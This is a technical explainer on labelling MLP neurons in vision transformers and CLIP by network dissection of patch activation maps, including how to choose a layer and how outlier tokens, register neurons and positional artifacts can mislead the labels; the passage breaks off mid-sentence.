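# Labelling the neurons of vision transformers and CLIP from their patch activation maps

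## Patches, neurons and the idea of network dissection

Neuron labelling is part of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. A researcher takes one small component of an image network, finds the pictures and parts of pictures that activate it, and gives it a name such as "dog" or "gravel". An image network has thousands of these components, often tens of thousands, and no programmer decides what each one detects. Training adjusts their weights until the network does its task, and researchers have to find out afterwards what each component does.

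Such a component is called a unit, the general term for any single coordinate of the network's internal activity that someone chooses to study. Network dissection, a well-known way of naming units, compares where in a picture a unit is active with where labelled things lie in that picture, so it needs a map of the unit's activity. Convolutional networks, the older of the two main families of image network, produce such maps by default. Vision transformers (ViTs), the newer family, produce grids of numbers that look just like these maps, but finding out whether they mean the same thing takes some work.

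### A convolutional channel as a map

A convolutional network slides small filters over the picture. A filter is a block of weights, typically three positions high and three wide. At each location, the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinearity, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The filter uses the same weights everywhere, so its outputs form a grid, called a channel, with high values where its pattern occurs and low values elsewhere. If a filter has learned to detect wheels and a car stands at the left of the photograph, the high values lie at the lower left of the channel.

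Later layers apply new filters to the channels of earlier ones. With depth, the receptive field, meaning the area of the picture that can affect a single value, gets larger, and the grid gets coarser. ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), turns a picture of 224×224 pixels into maps of 112×112, then 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and finally 7×7, while the number of channels rises from 64 to 2,048. A unit in the last stage therefore gives 49 values for one picture, and neighbouring values correspond to positions in the picture 32 pixels apart.

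### One image through ViT-B/16

No filter slides over the picture in a vision transformer. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, took the transformer, a network design from language processing, and fed it pieces of an image in place of words. ViT-B/16 is their "Base" model with square patches 16 pixels on a side. For a picture of height H and width W and patches of side P, the number of patches is

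N = HW / P² = (224 × 224) / 16² = 196,

which makes 14 rows of 14. A patch holds 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, or 768 numbers, and a learned linear projection turns these into a vector of 768 values. That the two figures agree is a coincidence of the patch size: a patch of 32×32 pixels has four times as many numbers and still ends up as 768 values. The vector that represents one patch at a given layer is its patch token. The network adds a position embedding to each one, a learned vector specific to that place in the sequence. It also puts one extra token at the front, the class token, which has no place in the image and from whose final state the network reads its answer. So 197 vectors of 768 values enter the first block.

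There are 12 blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, here a small network of two layers). With LN for a normalisation step and z for the tokens, block ℓ computes

z′(ℓ) = Attention(LN(z(ℓ−1))) + z(ℓ−1)

z(ℓ) = MLP(LN(z′(ℓ))) + z′(ℓ).

Attention moves information between tokens. Its 12 heads work in parallel. For every token, each head compares the token's "query" vector with the "key" vectors of all 197 tokens, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the tokens' "value" vectors. The MLP processes each token separately. It widens the token's 768 values to 3,072, applies a smooth nonlinearity (GELU), and narrows the result back to 768. The block adds the output of each step to the token's existing vector rather than replacing it.

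An MLP neuron is one of those 3,072 widened values, read just after the nonlinearity. For neuron i at patch p it is

a(i, p) = GELU(w(i) · LN(z′(p)) + b(i)),

where the weights w(i) and the bias b(i) are the same for every patch. One picture thus yields 197 numbers per neuron. The number at the class token has no address, so it has to go; *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) leaves such extra tokens out on the ground that they contain no patch-local information. The remaining 196 go back on the picture in the order in which the patches came off it. Counting row by row from the top left, patch token 100 belongs in row 8, column 2, over the pixels 113 to 128 from the top and 17 to 32 from the left. The result is the neuron's patch activation map.

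Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) build their feature vectors this way in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, collecting the same entry from every patch. In one of their examples, a layer-5 neuron's map for a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road is bright over the gravel and dark over the lizard. ViT-B/16 has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 such neurons, so the maps for a single image would contain more than seven million values.

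An MLP neuron therefore has the form of a convolutional filter one position wide. It applies the same weights at every point of a 14×14 grid, much as a ResNet channel does. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) drew the same parallel in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* when they defined a ResNet "token" as all the channel values at one position. The table compares the grids, using layer sizes from He and colleagues and Dosovitskiy and colleagues.

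| Where the unit sits | Grid for a 224×224 picture | Pixels between neighbouring cells | Units in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, stage conv3_x | 28×28 | 8 | 512 |
| ResNet-50, stage conv4_x | 14×14 | 16 | 1,024 |
| ResNet-50, stage conv5_x | 7×7 | 32 | 2,048 |
| ViT-B/32, MLP of any block | 7×7 | 32 | 3,072 |
| ViT-B/16, MLP of any block | 14×14 | 16 | 3,072 |
| ViT-L/14, MLP of any block | 16×16 | 14 | 4,096 |

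A ResNet's grid shrinks with depth, while a ViT's stays the same size. In the final stage, where units for whole objects are most likely, ViT-B/16 has four times as many cells as ResNet-50. The grid also depends on the picture's resolution. Dosovitskiy and colleagues usually fine-tuned their models on 384×384-pixel pictures, which 16-pixel patches divide into a 24×24 grid. Anyone comparing maps from two models should check the grid sizes first.

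### Network dissection and its link to convolution

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) proposed treating each unit as a detector for one kind of thing in an image. Their procedure, which they compared to the way neuroscientists characterise biological neurons, is to show the network many images whose contents are known, record each unit's response, and see which content the response matches. These images are the probing set, and the possible labels are the concept set. Their dataset, Broden, covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For most of these it provides segmentation masks, which mark the pixels in an image that belong to a concept. The method labels each unit with the concept whose masks best overlap the regions where the unit is most active. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided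 by the area they cover together.

On the project's page, Bau and colleagues show units from the last stage of ResNet-152 that match trains with an IoU of 0.293 and dogs with 0.216, although the network was trained to classify places and its labels named neither. They also tested whether it makes sense to label single units. If meaningful directions were everywhere in a layer's activity, random mixtures of units would be as easy to name as the units themselves. They rotated the 256 units of the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, into random mixtures, which loses no information. The number of distinct concepts that the layer matched fell by 80 per cent. Individual units in AlexNet were therefore clearly special, but the experiment does not settle whether the same is true of transformers.

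Bau and colleagues designed the method around convolution. They score "every individual convolutional unit" and align each unit's map with the picture using the centres of the units' receptive fields. Their test networks were all convolutional, as were those in the longer account by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. This was a natural choice in 2017, because the main alternative inside those networks was the fully connected layer, where a unit gives one number for the whole picture and so has no map to compare.

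A year later, in *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned four convolutional networks to recognise cancer in mammograms. They used dissection to mark the regions that most activated each unit, and asked two radiologists and a medical physicist to name what they saw. They stated explicitly that the approach applies only to convolutional layers, because these maintain spatial information. Their reason is sound, but it supports a broader rule, which is that dissection requires a layer with one value per place, where each value relates to that place. Convolution was the only familiar way to get this in 2018, two years before the vision transformer appeared.

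### Why a patch's activation might not describe the patch

An MLP neuron in a ViT has one activation value per patch, but that value may not reflect what is in the patch. In a convolutional network, a value in an early layer cannot depend on pixels outside its small receptive field, whatever the network has learned. A ViT's architecture does not impose this limit, because the first attention layer comes before the first MLP and lets each token take in information from every other token. Even in the first MLP, the token for a patch of sky in the top left corner may contain information about a dog in the bottom right.

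Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each attention head gathers information in trained vision transformers. Some heads in the lowest layers already cover most of the image, while others attend mainly to nearby patches. Raghu and colleagues found the same mixture in the lower layers but only wide-ranging heads in the higher ones. The position embeddings contain no information about the two-dimensional layout when training starts, so the network has to learn every spatial relation from scratch. Because the classifier uses only the class token, the training objective does not directly reward a patch token for continuing to describe its own patch.

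If a neuron detects dogs, but attention has moved information about the dog into the sky tokens, the neuron's activation map will show the sky. The map will overlap well with the segmentation mask for "sky" and not at all with the mask for "dog", so the neuron will be wrongly labelled "sky", with a fairly high score that doesn't reveal the error.

Other features of the architecture help a token keep representing its patch. Each block adds to the token's vector, so the patch's initial contribution remains in the sum, and the MLP never mixes tokens. These features make it plausible that a token stays with its patch, but they don't guarantee it, so in a ViT one has to measure locality, the degree to which a unit's activation is confined to a small region of the image. Ghiasi and colleagues found that maps stay local in every layer of ViT-B/16 except the last, and they called this surprising.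 But patches in the upper layers of CLIP store information about the whole image, which Joseph's *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* lists as unexplained. A patch token that does this and has an abnormally large vector is called an outlier token, and a few such tokens can make a map badly misleading.

### CLIP, polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders

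*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors in a shared space. For each batch of N image-text pairs, training raises the similarity between the vectors in the N matching pairs and lowers it in the N² − N mismatched pairs. Each batch held 32,768 matching pairs, which gave about a billion mismatched ones.

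The finished model can score how well any phrase fits any picture, so it is useful for labelling neurons in other networks when no masks exist. CLIP's own image encoder can also be dissected. Radford and colleagues trained five versions with ResNets and three with vision transformers, including ViT-B/16, so the patch arithmetic above applies here too. Some neurons in these encoders are multimodal, meaning they respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and written words.

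Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are a problem for any method that labels single units. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe one in the convolutional network InceptionV1 that is active for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite it contain whiskers and furry legs as well as shiny bonnets, so it is not responding to some subtle likeness between cats and cars. They suspect superposition, in which a network spreads each feature over many neurons and so fits in more features than it has neurons. Bau and colleagues' network dissection keeps only the top-ranked concept for each unit, so it would label this neuron a cat detector or a car detector, and either label would leave out much of what the neuron does.

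Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to pull such mixtures apart. An SAE is a small extra network that someone trains on the activations of a finished model. It encodes an activation vector v into a longer list of values φ(v), most of them zero, and decodes that list into a reconstruction v̂. In the simplest version, training minimises

‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖φ(v)‖₁,

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises large values in the list, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry in the list corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space, an SAE feature, which a researcher can study in place of a neuron.

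*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the method to a CLIP vision transformer and scores each unit by how similar the images that activate it are. The best original coordinate scored 0.01 in every layer tested, while the best SAE features scored at least 0.57, even when the SAE was no wider than the layer. These figures cover only the top scorers in each group. They also come from SAEs run on the class token's main vector, so they don't measure MLP neurons or involve patch activation maps. An SAE can instead run on every patch token, which gives each feature a patch activation map, but these maps raise the same doubts about location as a neuron's map does.

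## Choosing the layer and the kind of unit

The CLIP coordinates that scored so badly against SAE features belonged to a token's main vector, which each block adds to. That vector is only one of several places to look, since a transformer block produces five sets of numbers for every patch. All five can be mapped onto the image grid, but they differ a good deal in how often a single coordinate is meaningful.

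### The candidates in one block

In each block of ViT-B/16, a token's query, key and value each have 768 numbers, 64 for each of the 12 heads. The MLP has 3,072 neurons, and the block outputs 768 numbers for each token. Every block adds to the same running sum, which researchers call the residual stream, so each output is one coordinate of the residual stream after that block.

Over 12 blocks, this gives 27,648 query, key and value coordinates and 9,216 block outputs, in addition to the 36,864 MLP neurons. A dissection program will print a best match for any of them, whether or not the coordinate corresponds to anything in particular. A bad choice therefore produces a full table of labels, many of them accidental, with no error message.

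### Generating pictures that excite a unit

Ghiasi and colleagues compared the candidates by activation maximisation, which means generating a picture that excites a unit as strongly as possible. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels over 400 steps to raise the sum of the unit's values at all patches,

L(x) = Σₚ a(i, p),

where x is the picture and a(i, p) is unit i's value at patch p. Left to itself, this kind of search tends to end in fine-grained static that excites the unit and looks like nothing. So they penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and at every step they worked with eight altered copies of the picture, which they shifted by up to 32 pixels, recoloured and blurred with noise. They then set each finished picture beside the photographs that most activated the same unit. The photographs came from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000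 classes.

The method failed on keys, queries and values. The generated pictures were full of high-frequency patterns, and those from early layers looked much like those from deep ones. The inputs to the attention layers, which are the previous block's outputs, worked slightly better, giving roughly meaningful pictures in early layers but muddled ones in deeper layers. MLP neurons, read after the GELU, gave clear results. Early blocks produced edges and textures, later ones produced parts and then whole objects, and the generated pictures agreed with the photographs. Ghiasi and colleagues then visualised 38 pretrained models, including ten versions of Swin, a transformer whose grid shrinks with depth, and found that the method also worked on them.

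They hypothesise that width explains the difference, because a ViT has to pack a lot of information into 768 numbers and each number ends up serving several concepts, whereas 3,072 neurons leave more room to keep concepts apart. The experiment can't confirm this, because the MLP layer differs from the other candidates in both its width and its nonlinearity. They also judged the pictures by eye. Following this work, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested only MLP units in their ViTs. They did not use its procedure for generating pictures, because one of the steps seemed to them hard to justify.

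### Why a nonlinearity gives a coordinate a better claim

There is a second explanation, which has nothing to do with width. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) distinguishes layers with a privileged basis, where something in the network's design encourages features to line up with single coordinates, from layers without one. The residual stream of a transformer falls in the second group. Every layer that writes to it adds the output of a matrix, and every layer that reads from it multiplies by another matrix. Suppose someone rotates the whole stream by a rotation matrix R and corrects the reading matrix W to match. Then

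(W Rᵀ)(R z) = W z,

so the network gives the same answer for every picture, although each of its 768 block outputs is now a blend of the old ones. (The normalisation step rules out some rotations, but leaves plenty.) If the coordinates can change this much without any effect, there is little reason to expect the original ones to mean something individually.

Keys and queries can also be rotated freely within a head, because attention uses them only through their dot product, and (Rq)·(Rk) = q·k for any rotation R. Values can be rotated too, because they pass through a weighted sum and then a matrix that can absorb the rotation. If this explanation is right, the failures that Ghiasi and colleagues saw would have happened at any width.

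MLP neurons are different because GELU acts on each number separately. Rotating the 3,072 values before the GELU gives a different result from rotating them after it, so the axes are fixed, which encourages features to align with them during training. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models, chose MLP neurons over the residual stream for this reason. GELU also squeezes all negative inputs into the range between about −0.17 and zero, so the dark parts of a map are flat and the bright parts stand out.

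*Toy Models of Superposition* stresses that a privileged basis makes a neuron more likely to have a single meaning but does not guarantee it. For example, one InceptionV1 neuron responds to both cats and cars, even though its layer has a nonlinearity and therefore a privileged basis.

Recent work mostly supports the division, with one exception. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) finds privileged axes in the MLP and attention branches of transformers but none in the residual stream. The attention result does not justify labelling single key or query coordinates, which can still be rotated without changing the layer's output, but it suggests that attention layers contain more structure than the failed pictures indicate. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that some residual coordinates in language models are privileged. It suggests that a block output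 that gets most of its input from a few MLP neurons may respond to the same things they do. This would need to be tested in image models, but it means that a block output with a convincing label isn't necessarily a fluke.

The rotation test that Bau and colleagues ran on AlexNet would be a good way to test this in a given ViT. Applying it to the 3,072 MLP neurons of one block would also separate the two explanations, because rotation doesn't change the layer's width. A large fall in the number of distinct concepts would support the nonlinearity explanation, and no fall would suggest that width is the explanation.

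Labelling the block outputs at all 12 depths and adding up the concepts may also count one detector several times, because the skip connections carry each coordinate forward from block to block. Ghiasi and colleagues noticed that the same coordinate gave similar pictures in different layers.

### How location holds up with depth

After choosing the MLP, one still has to choose a block. The gravel neuron in block 5 was one of several whose maps follow the outline of something in the picture. Another, in block 6, responds to grass together with snow, and its map for a photograph of a wolf is bright over the surroundings and dark over the animal. Maps in the last block no longer follow outlines. Ghiasi and colleagues show a neuron there that responds to shopping carts, and its map is nearly uniform across the picture.

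A masking test checked whether neurons respond to what is in each patch. For each neuron, the test used the images that activate it most and counted a patch as active if the neuron's value there was above 0.5. It blacked out all the inactive patches, then a growing share of the active ones, and ran the altered images through the network. If a neuron responds to what is in each patch, hiding 40 per cent of its active patches should leave about 60 per cent of them active. Both the number of active patches and the sum of their values fell linearly in this way in every layer except the last.

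The count is more informative than the sum. If a neuron pooled evidence from the whole image and had the same value everywhere, its sum could also fall in proportion, but its count would stay level and then drop sharply. The test is biased because it uses only each neuron's strongest images, where a clear response is most likely.

Ghiasi and colleagues then measured what the tokens of ViT-B/16 contain at the end of the network. In the table, top-1 accuracy is the share of ImageNet validation images for which the model ranks the correct class first.

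| What the final classifier reads | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Class token, normal network | 84.20% | 97.16% |
| Class token, cut off from the patches until block 12 | 78.61% | 94.18% |
| A single patch token, average over positions | 75.75% | 90.99% |
| A single patch token, best position | 80.16% | 95.65% |

For the second row they removed the class token from blocks 1 to 11, so that patches exchanged information only with one another. Before block 12 they inserted a fixed class token, computed without any image. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points, but the network still classified more than three quarters of the images correctly. One block is therefore enough for the class token to collect most of the information needed for classification, and the earlier blocks can process the patches without it. The drop in accuracy suggests that the earlier blocks normally contribute something to the class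 token as well.

The last two rows concern the patches directly. Ghiasi and colleagues took the classifier trained on the class token and applied it, unchanged, to one patch token at a time. Averaged over positions, a single patch token gave the right class for 75.75 per cent of images, and the best position came within about four percentage points of the normal network's accuracy. After the last block, then, even a corner patch's token generally contains enough information to classify the whole image. They compare this block to the average pooling at the end of a convolutional network, except that the ViT learns the operation.

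The evidence that tokens have lost local information comes from the uniform maps and the masking test. The accuracy figures can't establish this, because a token of 768 numbers has room for both the class of the image and a description of its own patch.

### The disagreement over the last block

Raghu and colleagues had concluded a year earlier that ViTs preserve location through to the final block. They compared tokens with image patches using centred kernel alignment (CKA). The CKA between a token and a patch is high if, across thousands of photographs, those with similar vectors at that token also tend to have similar pixels at that patch. In the final block, interior tokens matched their own patch best, while edge tokens also matched other edge patches.

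They traced this to the skip connections. In late blocks, the attention layer's output depends on the whole picture, but once the block adds that output to the existing token, the sum depends most on the token's own patch. The match between token and patch became much weaker when they trained a ViT to average all its patch tokens instead of reading a class token.

Much of the conflict arises because the two groups measured different things. CKA compares whole token vectors and does not change when the coordinates are rotated, so it can't be used to tell what any single neuron does. Its result is also relative, since a token can resemble its own patch more than any other patch and still encode the class of the image. The final vector may therefore keep a clear trace of its patch while individual neurons in the last MLP respond to the whole image. The evidence from Ghiasi and colleagues is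 more relevant to labelling neurons.

Raghu and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier on each patch token, with ten images per class. In a ViT with a class token, these classifiers did poorly even at the top of the network, which is hard to reconcile with 75.75 per cent. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, support Ghiasi and colleagues. They applied each model's own classifier to its last-block patch tokens and found that the correct class ranked first 60.73 per cent of the time in ViT-B/32, 67.04 in ViT-B/16 and 72.58 in ViT-L/16. The results may differ because Raghu and colleagues mostly studied models trained on JFT-300M, a different image collection, while Vilas and colleagues and Ghiasi and colleagues used models already fine-tuned on ImageNet's classes.

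Vilas and colleagues also used segmentation masks to separate patches on the object from patches off it. In ViT-B/32, 71.91 per cent of the patches on the object ranked the correct class first, against 56.24 per cent of the others. Location information is therefore weaker in the last block but not gone. When they deleted the object's tokens from the input, 38.68 per cent of the remaining patches still ranked its class first. Much of the class information in background patches must therefore come from the background itself, as when savannah makes a zebra likely. The other 18 points or so depended on the object being in the picture. They also found that class information builds up over many blocks, which suggests a more gradual change than the sudden loss Ghiasi and colleagues describe.

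A simpler reason to avoid the last block applies to models that read their answer from the class token. In these models, patches can no longer influence that token after the last block's attention layer, and the block's MLP comes after that layer. The MLP's output at the patches therefore never reaches the classifier and gets no training signal, so a label based on a last-block neuron's patch map describes activity that has no effect on the answer. Vilas and colleagues give this as the reason why the MLP contributes most to the class in the second-to-last block in most of their models, and why the exception was the model that averages its patches.

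### CLIP, DINO and other training methods

Ghiasi and colleagues and Vilas and colleagues based their location results on classifiers. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) compared ViT-B/16 models trained in six ways. The models were a classifier, CLIP, DINO and MoCo, which learn to match altered views of the same image, and MAE and BEiT, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. They averaged the token vectors inside each object's mask, clustered the averages, and checked whether the clusters matched kinds of object. They did the same for parts of objects. In most models, the clusters matched best around blocks 9 to 11.

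They also recorded which block's outputs worked best for three tasks. Two of these, following a segmentation mask through a video and finding the same point on two similar objects, need information about location.

| Training | Mask through a video | Matching points | Classifying the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| CLIP | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| DINO | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| MoCo | 11 | 9 | 12 |
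| MAE | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| BEiT | 9 | 8 | 8 |

For the supervised model and CLIP, the best block for local tasks is three or four before the end, although the last block is best for classification. On the video task, performance drops less in the last blocks of DINO and MAE. These results come from whole block-output vectors, so they indicate where local information is plentiful but don't show that single neurons encode it.

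Newer DINO models also seem to keep each token's information local through most of their layers. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) reports that in most layers of DINOv2 a patch token draws mainly on itself and its neighbours, and that replacing the attention with a layer that never mixes tokens reduces performance only slightly. The last layer again gathers information from across the image. ViTs of this kind can still develop outlier tokens, as *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes.

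Two studies from May 2026 rank CLIP and DINOv2 in opposite orders. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, connected image encoders to a language model and named the visual tokens with SAE features that already had text labels. When a strong feature's label matched an object in the photograph, they checked whether the token that activated the feature most lay inside that object's bounding box. It did in 92.7 per cent of cases for DINOv2, 70.2 per cent for I-JEPA (a model that learns by predicting missing regions) and 20.1 per cent for CLIP.

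In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the patch tokens of six ViTs. They showed people examples of what activates a feature and asked them to click where it would be active in a new image. On a scale where chance is 50, a supervised ViT-B/16 scored 86, CLIP 79.7 and DINOv2 71.

The two results can both be right. Colin and colleagues scored people's clicks against heatmaps made by hiding random parts of the picture and recording how the feature responds, which shows what part of the picture the feature depends on. Kravets and colleagues looked at which token carries the feature. If CLIP's attention moves information about a cat into a background token, the feature still depends on the cat, so people click correctly, but the active token lies outside the box. This mismatch leads to wrong labels because a patch activation map shows where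 the feature is active, not what part of the picture it depends on.

The figure of 20.1 per cent probably understates how well CLIP encodes location. Kravets and colleagues found that CLIP's score rose with larger language models, so some of the misplacement must arise after the encoder. But DINOv2 stayed well ahead with every language model they tried, so anyone who labels CLIP neurons by location should trust the maps less than those of a DINO model.

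### Swin and other shrinking grids

*Swin Transformer* (2021) describes a network that, unlike a plain ViT, restricts attention to small windows of neighbouring patches. It starts from patches of 4×4 pixels and merges them between its four stages, so the grid for a 224×224 picture shrinks from 56×56 to 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7. In the early stages, a token can't receive information from the far side of the picture, so its position is a more reliable guide to where that information came from than in a plain ViT, much as in a ResNet.

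In Swin's last stage, attention is global again, because the common versions for pictures of this size use windows of 7×7 tokens, and one window covers the whole 7×7 grid. The map is also coarse, and becomes useless for small pictures. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used images of 64×64 pixels, which gave a grid of only 2×2. The third stage, with 14×14 cells and windows that each cover a quarter of the picture, is a better place to look for objects.

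### A rule for choosing

For a 12-block ViT trained as a classifier or as part of CLIP, the best starting point is the MLP neurons after the GELU in blocks 8 to 11. Earlier blocks are better for finding textures and simple patterns. Block 12 is a poor choice even if its neurons have the most impressive top images. In models that train their patch tokens directly, such as MAE, the last block may be usable, but this needs testing. In Swin, the third stage is the natural equivalent of blocks 8 to 11. If the research question is about the block outputs themselves, perhaps because another system takes them as input, SAE features are a safer unit than the raw coordinates.

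The choice of block is less certain than the choice of unit. "Blocks 8 to 11" comes largely from tests on whole vectors in one size of model, and applying the same proportions to a 24-block ViT is a guess. Repeating the masking test on the model at hand takes little work, and if the number of active patches doesn't fall in step with the number hidden, the choice can move a block or two earlier. A neuron that passes the test may still be hard to name. Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable connection between whether a unit had a clear local peak and how easily people understood it.

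## Recognising maps that mislead about location

A map from a well-chosen block can still be bright in the wrong place. Some patch tokens stop describing their patch, some units respond to a position in the frame regardless of what is there, and attention can bring in information from another part of the picture. Researchers have documented all three problems, but mostly in whole token vectors and SAE features. They have not measured how often these problems spoil a single neuron's label, so we have to infer the effects on labels from how dissection works.

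### Outlier tokens

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that a few patch tokens in many ViTs have vectors about ten times as long as the rest. In the 40-layer version of DINOv2, most tokens had a norm (vector length) below 100, but 2.37 per cent were above 150. These outliers separated from the other tokens around layer 15 and appeared only after a third of training. They also occurred in OpenCLIP, an open-source reproduction of CLIP, and in DeiT-III, a supervised classifier, but not in the original DINO.

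Outliers tend to form on patches that look almost the same as their neighbours, such as plain background, and are more common near the edges of the picture than in the middle. Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single DINOv2 tokens to find out what the outliers contain.

| What the linear model predicts | Ordinary token | Outlier token |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's position (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
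| The patch's pixels (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| ImageNet class (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |

An outlier token on a patch of empty sky thus contains little information about that patch, but it is useful for identifying the aircraft in the photograph. Darcet and colleagues interpret this to mean that large, well-trained models reuse the tokens of uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

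A neuron that is active at these tokens will have a map with a few bright cells in the sky or on a blank wall. If the sky fills 60 of a picture's 196 patches and four of those are outliers, the map's IoU with the "sky" mask is 4/60, or about 0.07. That is low, but "sky" will still be the top-ranked label if no other concept scores higher.

The direction of an outlier token's vector can make a neuron active there whatever the patch shows. The norm alone can't cause this, because the normalisation step rescales every token before the MLP. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid et al., 2025) traces the outliers to a few MLP neurons that write large values into the same few coordinates of the token. Any later neuron with large weights on those coordinates could be active at every outlier.

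In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, the outliers appear after the MLP of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons are consistently very active on them. In DINOv2's ViT-L/14, they appear at layer 17, with fewer than 25 such neurons. Jiang and colleagues call these register neurons and find them by averaging each neuron's activation over the outlier positions in many images. To test whether the neurons cause the outliers, they copied each neuron's highest activation into a chosen patch and set the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. The outliers moved to that patch. They did not move when the same was done with random neurons, even with equally high values copied in.

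Register neurons are especially hard to label by network dissection. Their maps are sparse and match the outlier positions almost perfectly, so they look like the maps of good detectors, but the neurons' function is unrelated to any particular thing in the picture. Jiang and colleagues note that correlating activations with image features can't uncover such a function. Network dissection relies on such correlations, so it would probably name these neurons after whichever plain surface is most common in the probing set.

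### Finding and removing outliers

The basic check is to plot the norms of all patch tokens over a few thousand images and look for a second peak. The cutoff for outliers has to suit the model. Jiang and colleagues used 75 for OpenCLIP and 150 for DINOv2. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) instead used the top 2 per cent of norms in each model. This rule always labels some tokens as outliers, even in a model without a second peak.

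Their replication also shows that model size doesn't reliably predict outliers. Darcet and colleagues had found outliers only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes, but Baxevanakis and colleagues found them in small versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, and the base OpenCLIP model was worse affected than the much larger "Huge" one. Attention maps can't replace norms for finding outliers, because some patches in DINOv2-L receive much of the class token's attention without having a high norm. In Swin, high-norm tokens cluster on meaningful regions and predict their own pixels slightly better than other tokens do, so discarding them could remove useful data.

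Darcet and colleagues removed the outliers from the patches by training the model with a few extra tokens, called registers, which have no place in the image and are discarded at the output. This worked in all three model families they tried. The ordinary patches kept their local information. A linear model could predict their position 65.8 per cent of the time with registers and 66.3 per cent without.

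This requires training a new model. Jiang and colleagues instead add one blank token to a trained model and move the register neurons' activations there, which cleans up the maps and leaves OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy unchanged. Setting those activations to zero lowered accuracy by about 20 per cent, so they have to be kept somewhere.

An option that takes less compute for labelling is to leave the outlier positions out of every map and set aside any neuron whose map closely matches the map of norms. This follows from the findings above but still needs testing on actual labels. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) applies a similar idea by training separate SAEs on ordinary, high-norm and register tokens, but it uses DINOv2-small, in which Baxevanakis and colleagues saw no clear outliers.

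### Units that respond to position in the frame

A neuron may respond to a patch's position embedding instead of its content. If a neuron is active along the top edge of every picture, its map will overlap well with masks for "sky" and "ceiling", because these usually appear at the top of photographs.

In *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding*, Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2026) found this kind of error in DINOv3-Large, a successor to DINOv2. They sorted patch vectors from many photographs into 27 clusters and matched the clusters to 27 labelled categories. Patches along the top and bottom of the frame formed separate clusters, which the matching assigned to "ceiling" and "floor" whatever the photographs showed. The study clustered whole vectors, not single neurons, but a positional neuron could be mislabelled in the same way.

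Yu and colleagues separate this positional effect from locality bias, the tendency of a token to attend to its neighbours. Locality bias helps keep a map accurate, since information doesn't travel far. A positional effect makes the map look alike in every picture. They measure it with normalised mutual information,

I(P; C) / H(C),

where P is a position in the frame, C is the cluster found there, I is the information that one gives about the other, and H is the entropy of the clusters. The score is zero if position gives no clue to the cluster. The true labels score above zero too, because sky really is usually at the top, so the useful figure is how far a model exceeds them.

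Among the ten models Yu and colleagues tested, positional effects were strongest in the keys of those trained to fill in hidden patches, including MAE, DINOv2 and DINOv3. In DINO's keys the effect was confined to the early layers, while in MAE's it became strong from the middle of the network. Block outputs showed much weaker effects, except in the last layers of DINOv3. MAE also keeps a strong locality bias through its last layer, so local attention does not rule out positional units. Yu and colleagues did not examine MLP neurons, and how many of those are positional remains open.

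Block-shaped artifacts have been seen in CLIP's block outputs. *Denoising Vision Transformers* (2024) attributes artifacts of this kind to position embeddings. It found that they stay in roughly the same part of the frame when the content changes, and that a DINOv2 trained without position embeddings lacks them. According to *What DINO saw* (2026), the artifacts also resemble the model's output for an input of zeros. This suggests testing a neuron by running a blank picture through the network, which takes very little compute. Any pattern in the resulting map can't come from content.

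A second test uses averages. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) splits each token's activation into an overall mean, a part that depends on position and a remainder that depends on content. For the value of neuron i at patch p in picture x, the same split would be

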